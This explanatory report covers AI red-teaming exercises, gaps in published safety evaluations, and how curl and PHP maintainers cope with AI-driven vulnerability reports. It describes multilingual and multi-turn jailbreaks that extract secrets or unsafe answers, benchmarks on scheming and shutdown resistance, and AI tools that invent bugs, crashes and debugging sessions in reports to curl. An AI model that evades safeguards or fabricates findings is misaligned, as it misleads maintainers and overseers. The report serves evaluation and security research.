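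A second challenge, in January 2026, brought in more than 80 people from 14 countries to test whether applications leaked protected data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes one application that leaked its secret in English after more than an hour and 58 techniques, but in Khmer at the first simple question. Nobody had tested Khmer in 2024, because Cambodia hadn't taken part. The organisers also made the points for each challenge depend on how often participants solved it. If rarer successes earned more, as is usual in such contests, participants had a reason to try challenges that fewer people had solved.

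Some gaps appear only when testers know how people will use a product. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) describes a Thai bank that submitted an internal chatbot, meant only to explain staff benefits, to a separate Singaporean testing scheme. When asked in Thai about the stock market, the chatbot named particular shares in a way that employees could have taken as investment advice.

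### Users and settings that red teamers leave out

Much red teaming happens outside public events, among researchers who build sets of hostile prompts for others to reuse. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or use such sets. Fifteen were PhD students, and all had a background in computer science. Several had met experts from other fields through their research, but none had worked with one on red teaming.

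Nineteen of the 22 practitioners studied only single exchanges, in which a tester sends one prompt and judges one answer. They knew this was a limitation. One explained that a model may refuse an openly dangerous request but supply the same information over several turns if the user hides the purpose. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also cite research in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English.

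The interviewers found that practitioners seldom asked who a failure would harm. Practitioners tested for a generic user and did not consider how risks might differ for teenagers or older people. They also gave little thought to where someone would use the model. One foreign researcher struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law at home differed from the law where the research took place.

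Reusing other people's prompts spreads these omissions. Ten of the 22 worked from existing sets and largely inherited their definitions of harm. People who started from scratch also made personal choices. One team collecting examples of stigma kept those that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. Another practitioner favoured prompts about illegal acts over fake news about celebrities because they considered illegal acts more serious. That ranking is defensible, but everyone who reuses the set also adopts it, perhaps without noticing.

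Company red teams may do better. The interviewers looked for participants through public datasets and papers, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners they invited agreed to talk. The study therefore provides evidence mainly about academic work, whose datasets anyone can download.

### Whether automated red teaming fills the gaps

Testing AI models for a fixed list of behaviours has become very cheap. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan (2025) and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to provoke 44 specified behaviours in 22 models. About 62,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers paid out $171,800, or roughly ten cents an attempt. On several standard benchmarks, automated attacks find more weaknesses than people do, faster and for less money.

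In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) accepts those results but disputes the conclusion that human red teamers are becoming dispensable. A benchmark has a threat model, the set of harms, attacks and settings it covers. An automated attacker searches that set thoroughly, but its score doesn't measure harms outside it, and the standard sets mostly reflect English-language use and Western institutions. Gaikwad calls the difference between the people a test covers and the people who use the system the "threat-model coverage gap".

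Other fields have had similar gaps in testing. Cryptographers spent years testing the mathematics of their systems, while criminals robbed cash machines by exploiting faulty installations and careless procedures. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, mostly on people with light skin. Doctors later found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Researchers had published evidence of the problem 15 years earlier, but nobody had fixed it.

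Gaikwad agrees that it helps when developers learn about missed harms from real incidents and patch them, but points out that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. A harm in Yoruba is less likely to reach those databases, however quickly developers respond to the reports they do get.

Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model, using 75 harmful requests from a standard benchmark in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 in the other languages. Gaikwad's significance test overstates the certainty because it treats the 375 answers as independent, although they come from the same 75 requests. But if the true rates were equal, even the smallest difference, five unsafe answers in Tagalog against none in English, would occur only about 3%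 of the time. The translations and the grading raise larger doubts. Another AI model labelled every answer, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones.

Gaikwad's narrower claim seems right almost by definition, because even a perfect search of a list can't show that the list is complete. The stronger claim, that automation can't extend the list, has much less support. The experiment used machine translation and machine grading to find unsafe answers, after one person had thought of adding five languages. It reused the old English requests, so it tested known harms in new languages and didn't look for new kinds of harm. An AI model asked to criticise a list of biases for use in India could very probably suggest adding caste without help from an Indian sociologist.

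Gaikwad writes that it would count against the stronger claim if an automated attacker working from an English-centred list found local harms as often as local evaluators do. Making that comparison would be far more useful than running another contest on a fixed benchmark.

Local people may be harder to replace as judges than as attackers. In Singapore, a Thai team gave a model a false and insulting explanation of a Thai idiom, and the model repeated it. A grader who didn't know the idiom would probably have accepted the answer. IMDA found this kind of grading the hardest part of its exercise, and would have liked more than one annotator for each regional language.

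## Which AI risks published evaluations cover

The organisers of a red-teaming event publish a list of challenges, so anyone can see what they left out. Most evaluations of AI models follow no common list, and developers and researchers publish them one at a time, so someone has to sort them to find the gaps. In 2025, two groups did this using very different categories.

### Reports on social impact

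For a paper that later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Reuel and colleagues gathered the reports that developers published with 186 model releases between 2018 and 2025, and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored the reports on seven kinds of social impact. A report got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the results. Pairs of volunteers independently scored 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them.

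| Social impact | Average score at release | Release reports that omit it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.91 | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.72 | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 | 67% | 465 |
| Environmental costs | 0.66 | 59% | 154 |
| Financial costs | 0.54 | 54% | 164 |
| Privacy | 0.28 | 83% | 162 |
| Data and content moderation labour | 0.12 | 92% | 0 |

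The average scores are calculated from the paper's quarterly figures. In the third-party column, each source's result for each model counts separately, so a paper that tests ten models counts ten times. These counts also depend on the search terms. The terms for sensitive content included "harm", a common word in AI safety papers, while the only terms for labour were "moderation" and "labor".

Reuel and colleagues report an average score of 0.77 for what developers published about their own models, against 2.64 for third parties. The scoring puts developers at a disadvantage because they get a zero for every subject their release reports omit, while a third party that publishes nothing on a subject gets no score. Without the zeros, release reports average about 1.7, so roughly half of the difference comes from subjects that developers skipped and the rest from less detail on the subjects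 they reported.

Environmental reporting has declined most, from an average of 1.7 for models released in 2022 to 0.23 for those released in the first nine months of 2025. Bias reporting fell less steadily over the same period, from 0.94 to 0.57, and the third quarter of 2025 was its best since early 2023. Reuel and colleagues also found declines within single companies, so an influx of less forthcoming developers cannot fully explain the trend. Meta reported in detail on bias for its OPT model and the first two Llama releases, but mentioned it only vaguely for the most recent one. Results can also arrive late, as with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose fairness results came out a year and a half after the model did.

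The team also interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models, five of them at companies. One company employee said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. A third reason was that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. The interviewers found people through their own contacts, and under their interview guide, they were to show the charts before asking for an explanation. The interviews suggest plausible motives but don't show how common each one is.

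### What only the developer knows

Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot for a racist joke and publish the reply, but prompting won't reveal how many people labelled its training data, which countries they worked in or what they earned. Some researchers have interviewed content moderators, but linking those interviews to a particular model requires records that the developer holds. Identifying the sources of the training data also requires the developer's records.

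Outsiders can evaluate costs a little better. They published 164 results on financial costs, but these averaged exactly 1 out of 3 for each of Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google. A researcher can work out what it costs to complete a task with a model, but can't see what the developer spent on building it. Environmental estimates require knowing how much computing was used and where the data centre is, and one interviewee complained that some computing providers won't even disclose the data centre's zip code.

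When a model's weights are downloadable, outsiders can run it on their own machines and measure the energy it uses. Reuel and colleagues recorded 18 third-party environmental results for Alibaba, whose models in the sample all had downloadable weights, and none for Anthropic, whose models in the sample were all closed. But outsiders can't determine from a downloaded model how much energy its training took. Recruiting more volunteers would do little for these subjects unless developers also disclosed more.

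### Benchmarks sorted by the EU's categories

The other mapping study started from European regulation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the AI Act, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The code names four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. It also lists capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do).

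Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, asked how many questions in well-known public benchmarks test the 13 capabilities and nine propensities. They found 23 benchmarks in the public documents of five large developers. They kept five that seemed relevant to the code and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions, for a total of 194,955 questions. Human experts labelled a sample of 597. The team tested three language models on the same sample and used the one that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the full set. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

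A question could count towards several categories. Hallucination, where a model states falsehoods as fact, had 104,640 questions, discriminatory bias had 56,249, and unreliable performance had 36,258. Offensive hacking had only 31, weapons knowledge had 17, and autonomy had five. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research, or whether it would collude or come into conflict with other AI systems.

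The large numbers are inflated. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, because a wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues point this out, but they are less careful with harmful manipulation. Their 88.2% coverage figure for it combines every question on hallucination, bias and three other categories. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, concern a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

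Some labels are also hard to believe. Gemini marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully, and the same number as testing hallucination. Those counts would be odd for a difficult academic exam, and the experts had checked only 30 of its questions.

The zeros are more trustworthy but less surprising. None of the six benchmarks lets a model act on its own for hours, and a written exam can't show whether a model can copy itself to another server. The team defends its selection by saying that developers cite these benchmarks in public. This is fair for most of the list, but the team left out a SecureBio biosecurity test that its own table shows OpenAI and Anthropic using. Including it would probably have raised the count of 17 for weapons.

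### What had changed by September 2026

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard that grades 18 models on the code's four risks, using 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. Weapons and hacking look much better covered than they did in *Bench-2-CoP*. Three benchmarks bear on weapons and five on cyberattacks, although the dashboard shows some of these only as background and leaves them out of the grades. Much of this improvement comes from choosing more suitable tests, not from new ones. HarmBench, which includes requests for help with chemical and biological attacks, and AgentHarm, which includes requests for help with cybercrime, both date from 2024, a year before Prandi and colleagues did their count.

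Loss of control is still thinly covered. The dashboard has one entry for it, compared with eleven for harmful manipulation, which cover subjects from misattributed quotations to human rights. The loss of control entry is a multiple-choice test with questions about seeking power, wanting to survive, and siding with other AIs against human operators. It touches on collusion, which had no questions in the 2025 count. But it measures only a model's stated attitudes, not any of the three capabilities that scored zero.

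Anthropic's B+ for loss of control is based entirely on those questions. Readers may easily take such a grade to mean more than it does. When Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 people who had tried the dashboard, 20 felt they understood what a score represented, but only 10 felt they understood what it did not represent.

The team picked the benchmarks it thought gave the clearest evidence, so the single entry doesn't mean that only one public benchmark exists. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks, dating from April 2023 to March 2026, for AI agents, which are systems that use tools and take actions. Six test an agent's own tendencies, such as scheming or resisting shutdown, and nine involve several agents interacting. The survey rates coverage of autonomy and control as "moderate-high".

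Its lowest rating, "very low", goes to robustness and reliability, which includes agents acting on hallucinated information. Yet hallucination and unreliability were among the best-covered subjects in *Bench-2-CoP*. The two results are compatible because answering a test question wrongly is a different failure from inventing a file and then acting on its contents, but the category names don't show this difference. One person made the initial ratings, so they are rough.

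### Testing that public benchmarks don't show

A risk may have been examined even if a count finds no benchmark questions about it. The 2025 count found only 17 questions on weapons, but Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released that year because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. METR publishes assessments of loss of control. The UK AI Security Institute published its evaluation of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 13 April 2026, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites it.

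Neither mapping study counts this kind of work. Reuel and colleagues looked at reports from the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research but excluded them because they covered subjects, such as biosecurity, that fall outside the seven social impacts. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that specialists do confidential testing but argue that evidence outside the public record can't support public accountability.

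A competent private test closes a coverage gap, but because its results are unpublished, it does little to help a hospital choose between models or a volunteer decide what to study next. Volunteers who can't see which risks specialists have tested may duplicate that work, or may assume that specialists have dealt with a risk that nobody has tested.

### Different lists, different neglected risks

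Labour and privacy are the most neglected subjects on the social-impact list, and environmental impacts are becoming neglected too. The most neglected subjects on the EU list are the abilities that would let a model escape human control. Neither study's list includes the other's worst gap. The seven social impacts include nothing on cyberattacks or autonomy, and the 22 categories in *Bench-2-CoP* include nothing on carbon emissions or wages. Counting benchmark questions could not have detected a gap in emissions or wages, because a model's answers don't contain that information.

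Bias is on both lists because it had the second-highest number of benchmark questions but is missing from two-thirds of release reports. This is probably because many developers don't use the questions that are available. A single benchmark, BBQ, supplies 96% of the bias questions, and of the five developers whose documents Prandi and colleagues searched, only OpenAI and Anthropic used it. Getting more developers to run the existing questions would therefore do more good than writing another thousand.

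A longer list of risks would include both sets of gaps. The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into seven domains and 24 subdomains (*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, 2025). One domain covers socioeconomic and environmental harm, and another covers failures of AI systems themselves. Emmerson and colleagues used the repository to match benchmarks to risks but graded models only on the EU's four risks.

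### How much self-selection explains

In the coverage model described earlier, risks are neglected because reviewers prefer to examine others. This explains little about the gaps in coverage of labour and environmental impact. Outsiders lack the records they would need to examine labour, and the main change in environmental reporting is that developers stopped publishing figures they used to publish. Developers are choosing what to disclose about themselves, and a shortage of interested reviewers does not explain that choice.

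Researchers' preferences matter more where outsiders have similar access. Researchers can test a chatbot for hate speech or stereotypes through the same interface, yet they published three times as many results on sensitive content as on bias. The broad search terms may explain some of the difference. One interviewee thought sensitive content was easier to define and measure. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They classed 170 as testing known risks with predetermined triggers, and only two as discovering unforeseen behaviour. They think most benchmarks favour prompts that are easy to score.

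It is hard to tell how much of a gap in published evaluations comes from volunteers choosing their own subjects and how much comes from some risks being harder to measure. A researcher may freely pick an easy subject, but assigning that person a hard one would not make it any easier to measure.

Outside evaluators test some developers' models much more than others. They published 134 results on sensitive content for Alibaba's ten releases, but five for Hugging Face's five releases. Both developers made all of these models downloadable, so access can't explain the difference. Reuel and colleagues think evaluators choose popular models, which would also explain why American and Chinese models get most of the attention. However, their own sample also favoured well-known models.

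Expense probably limits published evaluations of dangerous capabilities more than evaluators' preferences do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* gives the example of ToolEmu, which uses a language model to imitate the software tools an agent would use. Its tests take about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real test environment, but 31% of the failures it reports are false alarms. Only five of the 40 agent benchmarks use live systems or real tools in isolated containers. Benchmarks closer to real conditions consistently find more unsafe behaviour, so the cheaper tests may give false reassurance as well as leave gaps. Secrecy also limits what is published, sometimes for good reason, since a detailed public test of weapons knowledge could be dangerous.

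None of these studies can show how much each cause contributes. They record what people published, and nobody recorded which subjects researchers considered and dropped, how long each test took or which results companies withheld. Reuel and colleagues also scored whether a report described an evaluation, not how good it was, so some subjects that look covered may still lack a competent review.

It would be useful to test what outsiders study after a developer discloses its labour and energy records. If they still ignored labour, secrecy could not fully explain the gap. The closest case in the current data is BigScience, an academic project with downloadable models. Outsiders produced seven detailed environmental results for its models and none on labour. But BigScience's own release reports averaged only 0.33 out of 3 on labour, so outsiders had very little labour information to study.

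## curl: when volunteers stop taking security reports

Unlike neglected AI risks, which have too few reviewers, the open-source program curl has so many people looking for flaws that its maintainers can barely keep up with the reports. In July 2026, they refused all reports.

curl transfers data over the internet from a command line, and its library, libcurl, lets other software do the same. It runs in phones, cars, televisions, printers and games consoles. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project almost 30 years ago and is still a lead developer, estimates in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that there are perhaps 30 billion installations. Another of Stenberg's posts that month said more than 20 billion, so the figure is rough.

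### Who maintains curl and who pays

curl has no corporate owner or umbrella organisation. Stenberg has worked on it full time since 2019, typically for 50 hours a week. The software company wolfSSL and customers with support contracts fund his work. The contracts also let some other maintainers work on curl full time. Security reports go to a team that had seven members in September 2025.

Most companies that depend on curl pay nothing. Apple has included it in its operating systems since 2001 but has never sponsored the project or become a customer, according to Stenberg. Two sponsors that joined in 2026 each give $1,000 a month, according to his newsletter *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026.

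Microsoft ships curl with Windows, and many commercial Windows applications use it, but only one sponsor pays for any of that use. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* in August 2026 that nobody on the security team used Windows, which made reports of Windows problems hard to handle. A few people offered to help after a news site reported the complaint. Stenberg welcomed them but warned that they would first need to learn the code, the network protocols and the project's way of working. In November Stenberg began writing a stand-in for Windows' encryption library so the team could test the Windows code on other systems.

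No law obliges the maintainers to fix anything, but Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, gives two reasons why they can't disregard reports: the project's reputation and the support contracts, some of which promise secure releases.

### How a report becomes a fix

In 2025, reports arrived privately through HackerOne, the bug-bounty platform. According to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), someone on the team replied within an hour on average. Several members then tried to reproduce the problem and work out whether it threatened security, which took hours to days. They dismissed most reports and moved ordinary bugs to the public tracker.

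When a reported vulnerability was real, the team and the reporter agreed on its severity (low, medium, high or critical) and wrote a first patch. The team then wrote an advisory explaining the flaw and gave the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It usually published the details with the next release, at most eight weeks away. The team added fixes for minor flaws to the public code early, without mentioning security, but held back fixes for serious ones until about 48 hours before the release to give attackers little time to study them.

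Most of this work is triage. In slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg put the work at hours to days per issue but said the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw.

### From invented flaws to real ones

The bounty programme began in 2019, and for most of its run the volume of reports was manageable. *curl bug-bounty stats* counts 477 reports, about six a month, and 73 of the 477 described real vulnerabilities. An outside fund paid reporters roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw and almost $5,000 for a high-severity one.

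In 2025 the volume of security reports more than doubled, and fewer than one in twenty could be confirmed. Many described problems that language models had made up. Stenberg's slides include a report in which the AI had invented the faulty function, the debugging session and the crash. In one week that December, the team received twelve reports through HackerOne and could not confirm any of them. Some good reports came by email, but Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of 20 December 2025 that it felt as if security reports had taken up the whole week.

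The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit made-up reports. It also moved its security reporting to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Submissions fell, although *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026 mentions that some worthless AI reports had already reached the new inbox. Stenberg wrote later that month that the move to GitHub had been a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

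Then the reports became more numerous and much better. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), another of Stenberg's posts, says that almost every report by then involved AI and that most were of very high quality.

| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty programme, first 477 reports | about 6 a month | 15.4% |
| 2025 | 3 to 4 a week by September | under 5% |
| March and April 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
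| One scan by Anthropic, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11.1% |

Ending the bounty may have deterred some people from submitting made-up vulnerabilities, but it can't explain why competent reports increased. Better AI tools are a more likely cause. Bounties also don't fully explain the earlier surge in reports, because HackerOne's figures showed that volumes at Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply.

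By late May 2026 curl was getting more than one report a day, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg's posts give different growth figures because some use 2025 as the baseline and others use 2024. The rate was uneven. One stretch of October brought about ten new reports a day, while a week in November brought eight in total.

The share of false reports is harder to determine, because an unconfirmed report may still describe a real bug. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that about 43% of the year's reports described bugs that were not vulnerabilities. Together with the 15–16% that described vulnerabilities, that leaves roughly 40% that described neither. These were not necessarily made up, since some people report behaviour that curl's documentation already explains.

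### The July pause

By May 2026 Stenberg was spending almost every day on the queue, working longer hours than before and worrying about the rest of the team. In mid-June the maintainers announced a "summer of bliss". According to *curl summer of bliss*, the HackerOne form would close on 1 July and reopen on the morning of 3 August, and nobody would act on reports sent to the security email address. The public trackers for ordinary bugs and proposed code changes would stay open. The maintainers also delayed the next release by two weeks to leave time for whatever had piled up.

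Customers with support contracts kept their full service. Anyone else with an emergency could wait until August or buy a contract.

The pause conflicted with a rule about CVE numbers. The curl project issues its own, and organisations that do so must respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg received a clear reminder of this before the pause. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he recalls replying that the maintainers could still ignore reports, and that the body above curl in the CVE system could issue numbers in an emergency. No emergency arose, so the pause didn't test whether anyone would enforce the rule.

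Some users thought the plan reckless. In a forum thread, *Curl summer of bliss (curl will not process security vulnerabilities in July)*, one critic argued that two weeks' notice invited attackers to start hunting for flaws that nobody would patch. The critic also objected to curl publishing a new version just before the break, and wanted the maintainers to take turns on standby. Other users replied that attackers search all the time anyway, that notice lets people who depend on curl prepare, and that companies wanting cover could pay for it. The maintainers had anticipated the complaint about attackers in their announcement, where they conceded that attackers probably wouldn't rest but said that they themselves would.

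A limited rota might have worked. The maintainers evidently provided some cover in July, since paying customers could still reach someone. One person could not have handled the usual flow of more than a report a day, but might have read only those whose reporters rated them high or critical. Stenberg later remarked that reporters almost never understate a flaw's severity, so this filter would have missed few serious flaws. However, it would have let through many exaggerated claims, and the person on duty would have had less time off.

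The maintainers felt relief within days. They reviewed proposed features, improved the documentation and returned to parts of the code they had neglected. Several other projects also took breaks. Someone sent one report to Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it.

Nobody bought a new support contract. Stenberg took this to mean that commercial users weren't worried. He may be right, but two weeks is also very little time for a large company to approve a purchase. Some may have reasoned that any serious flaw would affect so many others that somebody else would pay to fix it.

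When the pause ended, Stenberg did not know whether attackers had exploited it but said he would be surprised if they had. Security Affairs' *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* found no confirmed attacks using the flaws curl fixed in June. That is mildly reassuring about curl in general, but it can't rule out an attack in July through an unreported flaw.

### After the form reopened

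The first report arrived within 30 minutes of the form reopening, but the expected surge did not follow. The team received seven reports in the first week and confirmed one, which was of low severity. Some people may have lost interest while the form was closed or been on holiday themselves. A general summer lull is a weak explanation, because Stenberg also belonged to other projects' security teams that took no break, and those teams saw little drop in July.

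By early September the team again had an "extensive queue" of reports, mostly from the security company Aisle, according to *Daniel's week* of 5 September 2026. On 15 September Anthropic reported curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the report had arrived in early July, it would have waited about a month.

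That release, on 14 October, fixed 24 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. The team had stopped assessing reports for a few days beforehand to prepare it, according to *Daniel's week* of 16 October 2026, and one member of the security team had stepped down. The burst of ten reports a day followed within days.

The maintainers then stopped handling minor flaws in private. Since 26 October, people have had to report suspected vulnerabilities of low or medium severity on GitHub, where anyone can read them, comment on them or propose a fix. Stenberg (2026) admits in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity, so outsiders can now help with most reports, while the most serious ones stay private.

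### When finding flaws becomes cheap

Paying bounties made sense when finding a flaw took an expert days of work. Now that AI tools find flaws cheaply, the bottleneck is triage, as Valsorda argues. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a security software company, in which an AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours, which the company priced at $128,000, or about 400 times the cost of the scan. Contrast has a commercial interest in the problem, but even at three minutes per finding, the review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

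Better reports can make the shortage worse. Stenberg says in his slides that higher-quality reports take more time. A hypothetical team with 40 hours a week could just keep up with ten weekly reports that took four hours each. If more of those reports described real problems and the average rose to six hours, the team would finish fewer than seven a week, and its backlog would grow by more than three reports each week.

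AI tools have made curl safer. Stenberg credits them with 200 to 300 bug fixes in the eight to ten months before May 2026. But they are poor at telling a bug from a vulnerability. Of the 45 claims from Anthropic's scan in November, five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The maintainers had asked for the scan, partly because Anthropic had found September's serious flaw. Two weeks after the results arrived, they still had eleven of the bugs to fix, and Stenberg was wondering whether to stay in the programme.

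Discarding minor reports wouldn't solve this, because someone has to read a report to learn that it is minor, and if curl refuses a CVE number for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another body will issue one. The maintainers have instead raised the threshold for calling something a vulnerability, and they also postpone work. On 5 December, *Daniel's week* reported that another 25 low-severity findings from Anthropic would wait until after the next release, which already had 19 vulnerabilities to document.

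Meanwhile, features and ordinary maintenance get less time. In *Daniel's week* of 14 November 2026, Stenberg called it a challenge to find any time to develop curl.

### Whether curl is typical

A Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers suggests that large projects are under similar strain. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of incoming code changes were low quality or AI-generated, compared with about a quarter across all projects. Large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews, and their maintainers worried most about burnout.

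The survey is only indirect evidence about curl's main problem, because it covered proposed code changes, not vulnerability reports. It also grouped good AI-written code with bad code. Code changes became a burden at curl later than security reports did. In October 2026, after a steep rise in AI-assisted changes of mixed quality, the project limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time, according to *Daniel's week* of 24 October.

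An informal poll that Stenberg ran in April provides better evidence about security reports. People from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same rise in competent reports. Projects without the problem had less reason to answer, so the poll can't show what proportion are affected. But it does suggest that the rise was widespread, and that curl was unusual mainly in how badly it suffered from invented reports in 2025.

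### Sharing the work of triage

One response is for whoever runs the AI tool to check its findings before a maintainer sees them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft did this. They reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects, which spared maintainers most of the sorting. People who know the code still have to assess those reports and fix the bugs, and projects outside the pilot don't get this help.

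Handling minor flaws in public has brought more people to curl. *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026 reports that volunteers were picking up public bug reports and proposing fixes. The project had already merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, more than in any previous year, and five of the newcomers had each contributed at least ten changes. Many seem to have used AI tools. Stenberg welcomed the contributors but was spending more time than before reviewing their code.

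## PHP: what paying for security review changed

Developers of the programming language PHP went about two years without fixing a flaw that turned out to be critical. They had found it themselves, with the help of public funding, but couldn't agree on how to fix it.

PHP is used mainly to build interactive websites. Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, says that it powers nearly 70% of the world's websites and that its maintenance depends on a few volunteers working in their free time. Its security work depends only partly on volunteers. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, describes a small team that mixes volunteers with developers paid by the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit funded by sponsorship and grants. The Foundation doesn't direct the team.

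### A paid audit and an accidental discovery

In 2024 the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German government body that funds open-source software, paid for PHP's first external security audit in years. The nonprofit OSTIF organised the audit, and the security company Quarkslab did the work over almost two months. The auditors wrote a threat model, read code by hand, ran tests and checked the cryptography. According to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), they reported 27 issues. Of these, 17 affected security, with three rated high severity, five medium and nine low.

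The budget didn't cover the whole codebase, so the auditors concentrated on the most critical components. A funded audit can therefore leave coverage gaps too. The Foundation did at least announce the limit and invite sponsors to pay for more.

After the audit, a core developer on contract to the Foundation noticed the first signs of the critical flaw while fixing one of Quarkslab's findings. In general terms, PHP could corrupt its own memory when a request used up its allowance, and an attacker could exploit this to run code on the server. The discovery depended on paying both the auditors and a developer who knew the code well enough to notice the deeper problem.

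When the Foundation published the audit results in April 2025, it said PHP's developers had addressed all the identified issues. That may have been true of the issues the auditors listed, but the memory flaw was still open. Although the team had good reason not to publicize an unfixed flaw, a company that read the announcement could easily have concluded that PHP had no serious known problems left.

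### Why the fix stalled

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how the security team then developed several possible repairs, all with drawbacks. According to Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026), one repair would have broken existing software, another would have given attackers a new way to knock servers offline, and a third would have required changes to thousands of third-party extensions.

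The team made decisions by consensus, struggled to choose and feared choosing wrongly. Only a few developers understood this part of PHP well enough, and they had many other duties. In 2024 someone had theorised that an attack might be possible, but nobody had found a way to carry one out, and other problems had clearer effects. Work on the fix stopped and restarted repeatedly over months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and blames the team's decision-making and lack of resources.

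Some of this was reasonable at the time. A team with little time should usually deal with proven dangers before theoretical ones, and a bad repair to a component used in nearly every request could have broken many websites that no attacker had threatened. But decisions made by consensus tend to leave things as they are. Each repair had an obvious drawback that someone could object to, while nobody could yet demonstrate the risk of doing nothing.

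A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a team of five considers three repairs, and each member independently has a 60% chance of finding any given repair acceptable. If all five must agree, the chance that at least one repair passes is about 22%. If three votes are enough, it is about 97%. These numbers are invented, real colleagues persuade each other, and consensus doesn't always require everyone to agree. But the example suggests why a competent team may leave a flaw unfixed for a long time even when every member wants to fix it.

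Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that officials took no action in 2024 and that the Foundation decided against acting. That is less precise than the Foundation's own account, in which the team worked on several repairs but never settled on one. PHP's team apparently never made a formal decision to accept the risk. Such a decision would have left a written reason, and someone could have reopened the question when that reason no longer held.

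### Ten weeks from proof to release

PHP's security work received more money and outside help in 2026. In May the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that pays for open-source security work. The Foundation also got PHP into Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. Through that programme, the security company Calif began an audit on 30 July.

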